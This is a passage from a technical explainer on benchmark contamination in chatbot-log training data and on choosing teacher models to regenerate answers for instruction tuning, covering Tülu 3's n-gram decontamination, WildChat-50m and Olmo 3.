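After a developer has removed duplicates, templates and personal details from a log, it can still contain questions from the benchmarks that will be used to test the finished model. These are hard to spot by eye because a question from a school mathematics benchmark looks much like a homework question.

### How test questions get into a log

Some visitors to Chatbot Arena pasted in questions from published tests, probably because known answers made it easier to compare models. Zheng and colleagues warned that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, the two tests they used to evaluate their own fine-tuned models. Both models scored higher on MMLU than the 42.4 Llama 2 had scored before fine-tuning, and leaked questions may account for some of the gain.

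Logs and tests can also overlap because their text comes from a common source. Do-Anything-Now is a test made of jailbreak prompts that researchers collected from real use. Users were already copying these prompts from one another, so a log from the same period will contain many of them even if none of its users saw the test.

Some tests consist partly of users' prompts. AlpacaEval is sometimes taken for one of these, but real users supplied only a minority of its questions. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) lists the sources of its 805 questions: 252 from the test set of Self-Instruct, 188 from OpenAssistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. People wrote the Self-Instruct questions for the purpose, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's. Only the Koala questions, about 19% of the total, are what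 *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) calls "genuine user inquiries". None of the five sources is ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M or WildChat. (Arena-Hard, by contrast, takes its questions from Chatbot Arena's users, so a developer who trains on Arena prompts is training on the test's own source.)

### Tülu 3's procedure

Lambert and colleagues compared the prompts in each candidate dataset with every question in their tests. The comparison has three steps, each with its own threshold.

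The software first looks for runs of eight tokens that a test question $t$ shares with a training prompt $s$. A token of the test question counts as matched if it lies anywhere inside such a run. If the question has $n$ tokens, the matched share is

$$m(t,s) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\, i : t_i \text{ lies in an 8-gram that also occurs in } s \,\}\big|$$

The test question counts as overlapping if $m(t,s)$ is greater than 0.5 for at least one training prompt. All the matches have to come from the same prompt, so a question whose halves appear in two different conversations doesn't count.

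The team counted a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any one test. It had divided its tests into a development group, whose scores guided its decisions, and an unseen group, whose scores it did not look at until the end. It removed every dataset that was contaminated with an unseen test. If a dataset was contaminated with a development test, the team dropped it when doing so didn't hurt performance much, and otherwise deleted only the matching prompts.

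To see how this works, take a 40-word test question, counting each word as one token and ignoring punctuation:

> A bakery bakes 48 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. Each loaf costs 3 dollars to make and sells for 5 dollars. How much profit does the bakery earn over the two days if it sells everything?

If a user pastes in the whole question, all 40 words match. If the user stops after "to make", only 20 words match, which is not enough because more than half of the question's words must match.

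Now suppose the log contains the same problem with the numbers 60, 2 and 6. The unchanged stretches between the numbers are 3, 12, 6 and 16 words long. Only the 12-word and 16-word stretches are long enough to contain an 8-gram, so 28 of the 40 words (70%) match, and the procedure correctly flags the question. Lambert and colleagues report that n-gram matching caught, for example, mathematics problems that differ only in their numbers.

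A paraphrase goes undetected:

> On Monday a baker makes 48 loaves, then half that number on Tuesday. Making a loaf costs $3 and the price is $5. What is the total profit if no bread is left over?

The two versions share no run of more than three words, so the matched share is zero. Much lighter editing would also reduce it from 100% to zero. For example, changing every eighth word of the 40-word original would leave 35 words the same, but in runs of only seven.

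The 2% threshold also lets some questions through. A dataset counts as contaminated with HumanEval, which has 164 questions, if four of them overlap, but for MMLU, which has 14,042, it takes 281. A log with 250 MMLU questions therefore counts as clean and keeps all of them. Since the rule applies to each dataset separately, a mix of several datasets could contain more than 2% of a test even if each dataset is below the threshold.

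Comparing only prompts can also miss benchmark questions when a developer keeps the old answers, as the Tülu 3 team did with GPT-4's replies to its WildChat prompts. If a user asked for a coding exercise and GPT-4 replied with one from HumanEval, the procedure would not detect it. It would be sensible to check the answers as well in any dataset that keeps them.

### How much of each test is in the logs

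Lambert and colleagues published every overlap above 5%. The table gives their figures for the three user logs, with approximate numbers of questions for three of the tests. A dash means the overlap was 5% or less.

| Test | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT | WildChat, GPT-4 part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 46.5% (374 of 805) | 19.2% (155 of 805) | – |
| HumanEval (coding) | 17.7% (29 of 164) | – | – |
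| MMLU (knowledge) | 10.3% (1,446 of 14,042) | – | – |
| AGIEval English (exam questions) | 18.7% | – | – |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 10.6% | – | – |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.2% | 19.1% | – |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 8.9% | – | – |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 9.4% | – | – |
| JailbreakTrigger (jailbreaks) | 75.0% | – | 9.0% |
| Do-Anything-Now (jailbreaks) | 90.3% | – | 54.0% |

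LMSYS-Chat-1M is by far the most contaminated of the three. It contains 374 AlpacaEval questions, more than any one of AlpacaEval's five sources contains, so they must come from at least two sources. Someone may well have run all or large parts of the test through the site. Even without its ban on redistribution, this log would have been ruled out because it overlaps with AGIEval, one of the unseen tests.

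Size explains some of the difference between the logs, since a million conversations are more likely to match a test question than the roughly 241,000 in the GPT-4 part of WildChat. But it can't explain all of it, because ShareGPT is smaller still and covers a fifth of AlpacaEval. The purpose of each site probably matters more, because people went to the Arena to test models and to WildChat's chatbots to use GPT-4 for free.

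ShareGPT overlaps with about 155 AlpacaEval questions, almost exactly the size of AlpacaEval's Koala portion (156). That could be a coincidence, because the published figures don't identify which questions matched. OpenAssistant's overlap is easier to explain, because AlpacaEval took 188 of its questions from OpenAssistant. The English data in OpenAssistant's second release covers about 147 AlpacaEval questions (18.3%).

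The 54.0% figure for WildChat and Do-Anything-Now is the share of the test that appears in the log. The team deleted 5.4% of the log, or about 13,000 conversations, because it matched a safety test. This second share reflects how often users pasted the same jailbreaks. The two shares can also differ greatly in other datasets. Evol CodeAlpaca, a synthetic coding dataset, covered 70.7% of HumanEval, but the team had to remove only 3.5% of the dataset.

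The jailbreak figures may also overstate how many complete test prompts are in the logs. A jailbreak is usually a long template with a short request at the end. Two prompts with the same template will pass the 50% threshold even if one asks for malware and the other for an insult.

### Paraphrases and the case for embeddings

An embedding search could in principle find the reworded bakery question. Lambert and colleagues tried this but returned to n-gram matching because they found it hard to tell paraphrases from prompts that were only similar. For example, two word problems about bakeries can have nearly the same embedding but completely different solutions.

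Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) make the main case for looking beyond n-grams in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword test questions, trained Llama 2 on the reworded versions, and gave it the original tests. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM8K and from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU, about the same as GPT-4's MMLU score. A search for shared 10-grams found none of the paraphrases in a set of MMLU question pairs.

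The experiment is a worst case for two reasons. The MMLU models trained on the reworded test for 16 epochs, whereas a log might contain one or two copies of a question among a million other prompts. The n-gram search was also bound to do badly, because the rewording procedure checks each new version for overlap and tries again if it finds any. Users who retype a question from memory aren't trying to avoid detection. Still, real datasets contain accidental paraphrases that an 8-gram search would miss. The test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

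Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty with embeddings as the Tülu 3 team. No single similarity threshold worked for all of MMLU. A threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, and lowering it to 0.4 produced many false matches in algebra. They therefore used embeddings only to shortlist possible matches. For each test question, the software retrieves the $k$ most similar training examples, and a strong language model decides whether any of them is the same question.

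On reworded English questions from three MMLU subjects, this method had F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.97 out of 1, where both misses and false alarms lower the score. One of the embedding models, used alone, scored 0.11 on US history. This test is easier than a real search because half of the 200 question pairs were paraphrases and the other half were random pairs, which are rarely similar enough to be mistaken for paraphrases.

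So the objection of Lambert and colleagues applies to embeddings with a fixed threshold but is much weaker against embeddings with a judge. The judge needs only $k$ calls per test question, however large the log is. With $k=1$, the value that Yang and colleagues used on several real datasets, checking a log against AlpacaEval takes 805 calls. They found 21 reworded HumanEval questions in CodeAlpaca, whose prompts a language model had written, so datasets built without user logs can also contain benchmark questions.

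More recent work suggests that n-gram searches miss nearly all contamination of this kind. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for examples equivalent to test questions. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python, and for 76% of the problems in a test from the programming site Codeforces. They then applied published decontamination procedures to these matched pairs. Olmo 3's own procedure removed 5.8% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. The best single method removed 6.5%, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

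Those numbers depend on a broad definition, which counts a training example as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, even if it poses a more general problem. For example, one MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training example is code that does this. Programmers often ask chatbots for such code, so deleting every such request from a log would remove ordinary uses of a coding assistant. A model that learns to flatten lists from these requests has also gained a real skill. It seems better to delete reworded copies of a particular test question and keep common requests that happen to resemble one. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting scores on a second test from the same field as a control. If the score rises only on the first test, the model has probably learned something specific to it.

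### Leaked questions with missing or new answers

Leaked questions might do no harm once a developer replaces the answers in a log, since the answer key is gone. Some evidence supports this for questions that appear without an answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the pretraining data contained the source text for three tests but not the questions and answers. It also reports that contamination had a negligible effect on scores in most of the tests it checked.

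Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* by adding translation test sentences to the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. When they included both the original and its translation, scores rose by up to 30 points on BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Including only the original or only the translation generally had a smaller and less consistent effect.

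Instruction tuning is different because every training prompt comes with an answer. If a strong teacher model answers a leaked question, its answer is likely to be correct, so the developer has in effect recreated the answer key. Spiesberger and colleagues tested a similar situation. They split each of three tests in half, had Claude Opus 4.5 write worked answers to the questions in one half, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them. The table shows Olmo 3's percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning.

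| Test | Before | After, on the half in training | After, on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |

Leaked questions are clearly still harmful when they are given new answers. The gap between the two halves roughly measures how much the model gained from seeing those particular questions. It is about 14 points on MBPP, 5 on ZebraLogic and almost zero on MuSR. The rest of the gain must come from practice with that type of problem, or from imitating a better reasoner. The ZebraLogic gap probably understates the gain from seeing the questions, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained about half of that test.

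These models trained on half a test at once, far more than most logs would supply. In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 reworded MuSR questions, four versions of each of 125 questions, into 10,000 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through the data, three different models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those 125 questions than models trained on clean data, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test. They estimate that four copies per 10,000 examples is the natural rate for a single question, but including 125 questions at that rate makes 5% of the training data resemble one test. Ten passes is also a lot, since Tülu 3 used two. For Olmo 3, the advantage on the other half had not yet appeared after five passes.

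*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures how much deliberately training on test questions raises scores. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole tests averaged 53.3, compared with 42.5 for a model trained on 15,000 clean examples. One of the six scores did not change. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples did better than both, averaging 61.2.

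Decontamination seems to have had a small effect in Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues made two of their intermediate instruction-tuning mixes by running further rounds of decontamination, which lowered performance slightly each time. Some of each drop may have come from removing leaked questions that had inflated the scores, and some may be a real loss, because the deleted prompts were also useful practice. Comparing scores before and after decontamination cannot separate these two effects.

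High overlap therefore doesn't imply a particular amount of score inflation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), one of the two sources for the Tülu 3 team's use of 8-grams, estimates that 52% of the Natural Questions test was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. For PiQA and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense, both the contamination and the estimated gain were high. The other source, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), compared n-gram methods on 13 tests and concluded that the effect of contamination may be much larger than developers report. The likely size of the effect is even less clear for open-ended tests such as AlpacaEval, because they have no single correct answer to learn.

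Cleaning the prompts also does not remove the effect of test questions that the base model saw in pretraining, which can distort the results of fine-tuning. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models that had seen the MATH test set different numbers of times before being fine-tuned on MATH's separate training questions. When pretraining included fewer than ten copies of the test set, fine-tuning lowered the test loss. With ten copies it had no effect, and with more it raised the loss, because the models forgot some of what they had memorised. A developer who fine-tunes a heavily contaminated model could therefore wrongly conclude that a good set of prompts had made it worse.

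### Checking a model from outside

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only examine the model. Detection methods generally rely on a model assigning higher probability to text from its training data than to other text. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) tested how well this works after post-training on a realistic scale.

They trained the Olmo 3 base model with instruction tuning on 2.15 million examples, DPO on 260,000 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. At each stage, for each of four kinds of task, they set aside 250 examples that the model never trained on and picked 250 that it did. Both groups came from the same datasets, so a detector could not tell them apart by subject or style alone. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random training example above a random unused one, which is 0.5 for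 guessing.

The best of 13 methods averaged 0.558. It examines the fifth of the tokens that were least probable under the model, after adjusting for how predictable each position was. It did best on general questions from instruction tuning, scoring 0.758, compared with 0.544 on those from DPO and 0.491 on those from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning is easier to detect because it directly raises the probability of a particular answer.

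The amount of training data made a large difference. One method scored 0.922 when the model had trained on 10,000 examples but 0.517 when it had trained on a million. Comparing the model with its earlier checkpoint raised the best average somewhat, to 0.604, but outsiders often don't have that checkpoint.

Detecting leaked prompts from a chat log would probably be harder than these figures imply. In the instruction-tuning experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the strongest methods both the prompt and the exact answer used in training. If a developer has paired a test question with an unpublished answer from a teacher model, an auditor has only the question, and training usually doesn't raise the probability of the question directly. An auditor might do better by pooling weak evidence from hundreds of test questions, but would need a comparable set of questions that the model had certainly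 not seen. Without one, the auditor could easily get a false alarm. In another experiment, a detector separated general questions from mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.949, although the model had trained on neither.

Another approach compares a model's score on the published wording of a test with its score on paraphrases. A model that has memorised the wording should do worse on the paraphrases. But learning from leaked questions often helps a model answer the paraphrases too. *CleanScore* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs with planted test questions, in which this comparison missed between about half and all of the planted questions' effect on the score.

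Heavy memorisation is easier to demonstrate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes giving four public base models a few examples from each of 20 tests and letting them continue the text. Some models wrote out more of the test questions in full, with their options and answers. The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong, and recommends that developers routinely publish decontamination reports.

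Checking for benchmark questions is much more reliable when the training data is published, because anyone can search it. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, even though Ai2 had run its own decontamination and reported a ZebraLogic score. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

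## Writing answers to real prompts for instruction tuning

A cleaned log still contains the replies that users received. The sourdough question, for example, may come with an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The developer can train on that answer, drop every conversation that a weaker model answered, or generate a new answer with a newer model.

Training on the logged answers costs nothing extra, and each follow-up message still fits the reply before it. But the quality of the answers is limited by which models the service could afford. In the 2024 WildChat release, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the replies in about 76% of the conversations and GPT-4 in the other 24%. The GPT-4 chatbot had no traffic from July to October 2023 because the team had suspended it for budget reasons, according to a footnote in *WildChat*.

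A developer who keeps only the GPT-4 conversations therefore loses three quarters of the log. The remaining prompts may also differ from the rest, since people who chose the GPT-4 chatbot may have asked harder questions. Writing new answers avoids that loss, but it costs money, and later user messages may refer to the original replies that the new answers replaced.

### Vicuna and its 90% claim

LMSYS trained Vicuna to imitate ChatGPT's logged answers, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA as base models. It started from the training code for Alpaca, a Stanford model made by fine-tuning LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an older OpenAI model. To adapt the code to real conversations, LMSYS computed the loss on the chatbot's replies in every turn and raised the maximum length from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Training took one day on eight A100 graphics processors. LMSYS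 cut the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter model from about $1,000 to $300 by renting spare cloud capacity, which is cheap because the provider can withdraw it at any time.

The announcement said that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk and a note calling the test a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". GPT-4 wrote questions in eight categories, such as roleplay, coding and rough numerical estimates, and LMSYS selected ten from each. GPT-4 then scored Vicuna's answer and another model's side by side, each out of 10, for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The table gives the totals over the 80 questions.

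| Other model | Its total | Vicuna-13B's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, without chat training | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard, Google's chatbot | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The claim is based on the last row, but a ratio of points is hard to interpret as a ratio of quality. By the same arithmetic, LLaMA without any chat training had 74% of Vicuna's quality, which seems too high given how poorly it chatted. Vicuna's total also varied from 638 to 704 on the same questions, depending on which answers it was compared with. That 66-point spread is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

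Vicuna did less well when measured by wins, because GPT-4 scored ChatGPT's answer higher on 55% of the questions and Vicuna's as equal or better on 45%. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code, and it listed mathematics among Vicuna's weaknesses, so the test was unreliable on a subject where Vicuna was weak. The scoring criteria probably helped Vicuna too, because a model that imitates ChatGPT's long, well-organised answers will get points for detail even when its facts are wrong.

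The comparison with Alpaca is more convincing, since GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. But it doesn't show that real prompts caused the improvement, because Vicuna was also trained on answers from a better model, on more examples and on multi-turn conversations.

### Fine-tuning Llama 2 on three logs

Later in 2023, researchers repeated the exercise with Llama 2. Several of the results are roughly comparable because the researchers used the same 7-billion-parameter base model and the same test. HighQuality-7B and Upvote-7B come from the experiment by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, and WildLlama comes from the WildChat team.

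| Model | Source of the answers | Training tokens | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, without chat training | – | – | 3.95 |
| Upvote-7B | Open models, selected by users' votes | 19 million | 5.86 |
| HighQuality-7B | OpenAI and Anthropic models | 33 million | 6.03 |
| Vicuna-7B, version 1.5 | ChatGPT, through ShareGPT | 370 million | 6.17 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta's own chat training | – | 6.27 |
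| WildLlama | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, through WildChat | – | 6.35 |

(The WildLlama score is from *WildChat*, which gives 6.13 for Vicuna and 6.26 for Llama 2 Chat. The other scores are from Zheng and colleagues.)

HighQuality-7B came close to Vicuna-7B, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M are about as good as those in ShareGPT. The experiment can't really support this, because the answers changed along with the prompts. HighQuality-7B was trained on answers from several companies' models, while Vicuna's came from ChatGPT alone. Vicuna was also trained on eleven times as much text. If the extra text helped, the LMSYS prompts might be better than ShareGPT's. But almost any reasonable set of prompts might have come as close if more text stopped helping after the first few million tokens.

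Upvote-7B has a similar problem. Selecting conversations by upvote also selects prompts, since a visitor who types "hello" to two models has little reason to prefer either reply. So the 39,000 upvoted conversations are probably not typical of what people asked.

The largest difference in the table is between the base model and the other models. Upvote-7B, trained on answers that Zheng and colleagues considered lacking, scored 1.91 points higher than the base model. HighQuality-7B scored only 0.17 points higher than Upvote-7B. In 2023, most of the improvement on this test seems to have come from learning to behave like a chatbot, which even mediocre answers could teach.

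WildChat trained WildLlama on the conversations collected by 16 July 2023, keeping the logged answers. It used Vicuna's code and settings, including three passes through the data, so that only the data would differ. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, WildLlama beat Vicuna 31% of the time, lost 20% and tied the rest. It did especially well in roleplay and coding and worse at extracting information. The roleplay result fits the mix of conversations in the log, because a classifier labelled about 62% of a sample of English WildChat conversations as creative writing or help with writing.

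WildLlama's lead over Vicuna could come from WildChat's prompts, the GPT-4 replies among its answers, or the amount of data. Its lead over Llama 2 Chat is doubtful. WildLlama scored higher on the opening question of each MT-Bench conversation (6.80 against 6.41) but lower on the follow-up (5.90 against 6.12), and Llama 2 Chat won more often when GPT-4 compared their answers directly. Meta had also trained Llama 2 Chat on human preferences, a stage that WildLlama and Vicuna lacked.

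### Tülu 3 keeps the best logged answers

By November 2024, GPT-3.5's answers were no longer good enough to imitate. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues took 100,000 of the 241,307 prompts available in the GPT-4 part of WildChat and kept GPT-4's replies. They removed empty replies and any that mentioned a model or its developer. GPT-4o generated answers for prompts that had none and for datasets whose original answers came from a weaker model. The team wrote the replies to 24 questions themselves and repeated each one ten times in the training data.

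This rule filters answers by which model wrote them, so it keeps a careless GPT-4 reply and discards an excellent GPT-3.5 one. That is crude, but checking each answer would require a judge at least as reliable as the model that wrote it, and a developer with such a judge might do better to have it write the answers.

WildChat supplied a tenth of the prompts in the mix, while about 36% were mathematics problems, 15% were coding tasks and 12% dealt with safety and with requests a model should decline. To choose these proportions, the team first measured where a model trained on its previous mix, Tülu 2, lagged behind the best models. It then built a separate mix for each skill, ignoring every other test, to estimate how good the model could get at that skill. Finally, it combined these mixes and added, removed and shrank datasets until the weak skills improved. Real conversations were included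 mainly to improve general chat, so the team had little reason to let them dominate the mix.

A dataset's share of the prompts is not quite its share of the influence on the model. Suppose a training batch contains an answer about sourdough with 400 tokens and a solution to an algebra problem with 100. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be their total losses and $n_1$ and $n_2$ their lengths. Software can combine them in two ways:

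$$\frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{n_1 + n_2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1} + \frac{\ell_2}{n_2}\right)$$

The formula on the left weights every token equally, so the bread answer gets 80% of the weight. The formula on the right gives each answer half the weight, regardless of length. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used software library switched between the two depending on how it split a batch into smaller pieces. They fixed this by summing the losses without dividing, which weights all tokens equally and generally gave better results on their early mixes. With this method, prompts count for more when the teacher writes long answers, so a developer who replaces short logged answers with long new ones changes the balance of the mix, even if the number of prompts stays the same.

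### Fifty-four teachers for the same prompts

*WildChat-50m* (2025) keeps the prompts fixed while changing the teacher, which none of these projects did. Its researchers, at New York University, chose WildChat over LMSYS-Chat-1M for its variety and lower contamination with common tests. The collection covers 54 models (19 base models and 35 variants of them) released between July 2023 and November 2024. Each model took part in more than a million conversations.

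Regenerating the answers took surprisingly little computing time. The whole collection took about 10,000 hours on H100s, the graphics processors that many laboratories used at the time, or roughly 185 hours per model. A server with eight H100s could therefore produce an average model's answers in about a day. Times varied widely because the fastest model processed text more than ten times as quickly as the slowest.

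The researchers left the users' messages unchanged, even where a user was reacting to a reply that the new model had not written. The models' context windows ranged from 2,048 to 20,000 tokens, so some could not have read the longest pasted documents in full.

To compare teachers, the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 250,000 conversations from each of six models. The table shows how the students scored. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, GPQA has difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. All scores except MT-Bench are percentages.

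| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 41.0 | 6.86 | 37 | 29 | 30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini, 52 billion | 25.1 | 6.05 | 26 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 24.9 | 6.23 | 34 | 30 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 21.1 | 6.26 | 38 | 30 | 33 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 17.3 | 6.03 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Command R+, 104 billion | 13.4 | 6.05 | 28 | 31 | 32 |

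With the same user prompts, changing the teacher raised the AlpacaEval score from 13.4 to 41.0. It made almost no difference to GPQA, where the margin of error is about 4 points. The students of Qwen2.5 and Command R+ show this pattern most clearly. Qwen2.5's student has the higher average over the study's nine tests, but its entire advantage comes from IFEval and the three general chat tests. Command R+'s student is very slightly ahead on the other five, which cover knowledge and reasoning.

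Larger teachers did not reliably produce better students. Command R+, the largest of the six, produced the weakest student on AlpacaEval, while the student of the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored best on IFEval and MMLU-Pro. A teacher's own test scores were also a poor guide to its student's. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 were practically tied on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, yet their students were 16 points apart. Across six tests, the better of these two models had the better student only half the time. Six tests are too few to rule out a relationship, but the AlpacaEval gap alone is a good reason to try a teacher on a small sample before generating a million answers with it.

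A student model may also learn better from a teacher in its own model family. A Qwen2 base model with 7 billion parameters scored 27.1 on AlpacaEval after learning from Qwen2's own chat version and 15.9 after learning from the chat version of Llama 3.1. The Llama base model scored 21.1 with the Llama teacher and 17.3 with the Qwen2 one. A model may find it easier to imitate text similar to its own. The much larger Qwen2.5 raised both students' AlpacaEval scores further, to 36.7 and 41.0, so the teacher's strength mattered more than its similarity to the student on that test.

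### Style passes on more easily than knowledge

Two students of different teachers format their answers very differently. The researchers counted formatting marks in 80 MT-Bench answers from each of four models:

| Model | Bold phrases | Third-level headings | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 741 | 135 | 6,492 |
| Its student | 808 | 149 | 6,585 |
| Llama 3.3 | 406 | 22 | 6,411 |
| Its student | 331 | 32 | 6,207 |

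Each student closely follows its own teacher. The lengths are nearly the same for all four, so length alone can't explain why an LLM judge preferred the answers of Qwen2.5's student. In its written comments, the judge described those answers more often as comprehensive, complete and detailed, and criticized the Llama student's answers for lacking something or being unclear.

Facts transferred less well than style. On five of the 80 answers, Qwen2.5's student beat Llama 3.3's student but lost to Llama 3.3. The researchers read the judge's explanations and found that in four of these cases it had marked the Llama student down for factual errors. The student had learned the writing style of a 70-billion-parameter model but not its knowledge. This makes sense because every line of an answer about dense sourdough demonstrates tone and layout, while the few facts it contains about bread don't help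 with a question about tax.

The same lesson follows from comparing the student trained on Qwen2.5's answers with Meta's official chat version of Llama 3.1, which has the same base model. The student scored higher on AlpacaEval (41.0 against 30.8) but lower on MT-Bench (6.86 against 7.20), IFEval (37% against 42%) and MATH (6% against 12%). A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would wrongly conclude that training on 250,000 regenerated answers had produced a better model overall than Meta's full post-training.

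Some other changes to the answers had surprisingly little effect:

- Mixing the answers of two teachers did not improve the average score beyond that of the better teacher. On AlpacaEval, though, an equal mix of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 scored 39.9, almost as much as Qwen2.5 alone (41.7 with the same 500,000 conversations), so half the data was enough to pass on most of the preferred style.
- Cutting Qwen2.5's answers so that none was longer than Llama 3.3's left the average over nine tests practically unchanged, at 0.404 instead of 0.400.
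- Increasing the data from 100,000 to 500,000 conversations generally helped, but the gains tapered off sooner with WildChat's original GPT answers than with those of the newer teachers.

The last result is probably the best argument for replacing old answers, since it suggests that they limit how much a developer can gain from a large log. Individual scores need some caution, however. Doubling the data from Qwen2.5 lowered its student's MT-Bench score by 0.35, from 6.86 to 6.51, while its AlpacaEval score rose slightly, so the 0.17-point difference between HighQuality-7B and Upvote-7B may not mean much.

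### Re-Wild against the Tülu 3 mix

The researchers then built a complete instruction-tuning mix, Re-Wild, around the best teacher. It has three parts:

| Source | Conversations |
|---|---|
| WildChat prompts with answers from Qwen2.5 | 246,750 |
| Multiple-choice practice questions from MMLU's auxiliary training set | 99,800 |
| Synthetic algebra problems from Tülu 3 | 20,000 |

The parts were chosen by judgement rather than automated search. WildChat was included for conversation and instruction following, and the other two sets were meant to supply the world knowledge and mathematics that student models do not pick up from ordinary chat. The mix has 366,550 examples, 39% as many as the Tülu 3 mix. Two thirds of them use real user prompts, whereas WildChat makes up about a tenth of Tülu 3.

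Llama 3.1 averaged higher on the nine tests when trained on Re-Wild than when trained on the Tülu 3 mix or two other public datasets, Magpie and UltraChat. The advantage was greatest in general chat and in following instructions. *WildChat-50m* attributes the result to the choice of teacher, arguing that a good teacher made up for the dataset's small size and let it beat more carefully assembled mixes.

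The teacher comparison supports part of that argument, because changing only the answers can move a chat score by more than 27 points, and chat is where Re-Wild did best. But Re-Wild and Tülu 3 also differed in their prompts, proportions and number of examples, as well as their teachers. The multiple-choice practice may also have helped on MMLU-Pro, which was one of the nine tests. Measuring the teacher's share of Re-Wild's lead would require training a third model on Tülu 3's prompts with answers from Qwen2.5. If that model matched Re-Wild, the lead would be due to the answers.

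The nine tests did not measure coding or safety, to which Lambert and colleagues devoted more than a quarter of their mix. They also designed instruction tuning as the first of several training stages. The later stages raised their 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 34.5, so a weak chat score after the first stage was less of a problem for them than for a developer who stops there. Re-Wild looks like a good recipe for a small chat model on a small budget, but these results don't show that it would have improved Tülu 3.

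### Olmo 3 replaces the old answers

Ai2 stopped relying on the logged replies when it prepared the data for its next family of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two kinds of model, each with its own teacher for WildChat prompts. Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before it answers, so Ai2 used DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, to write both the reasoning and the final answers for these prompts. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which replies directly, Ai2 replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

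The Instruct mix has 302,406 WildChat prompts, three times as many as Tülu 3. WildChat's share rose only from 11% to 14%, because the whole mix also grew, to 2,152,112 prompts. The Tülu 3 team had only 241,307 GPT-4 conversations available, so at least 61,000 of the prompts in the new mix came from elsewhere in the log. Regenerating the answers with GPT-4.1 improved them and also let the team use prompts that GPT-3.5 had originally answered.

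To decide what to include, the team trained an older model, OLMo 2, on a base mix of 100,000 examples and then added one category of data at a time. Adding WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2. None of the other seven additions, which included code, mathematics, science and safety data, raised it above 6.8. WildChat also produced the highest average over eight tests (30.9, up from 29.0), though GPQA fell by 1.5 points and IFEval by 2.0. Across repeated runs, the typical standard deviation was about 1.2 points for AlpacaEval and 1.5 for GPQA, so the AlpacaEval gain is too large to be chance, though the GPQA drop could easily be chance.

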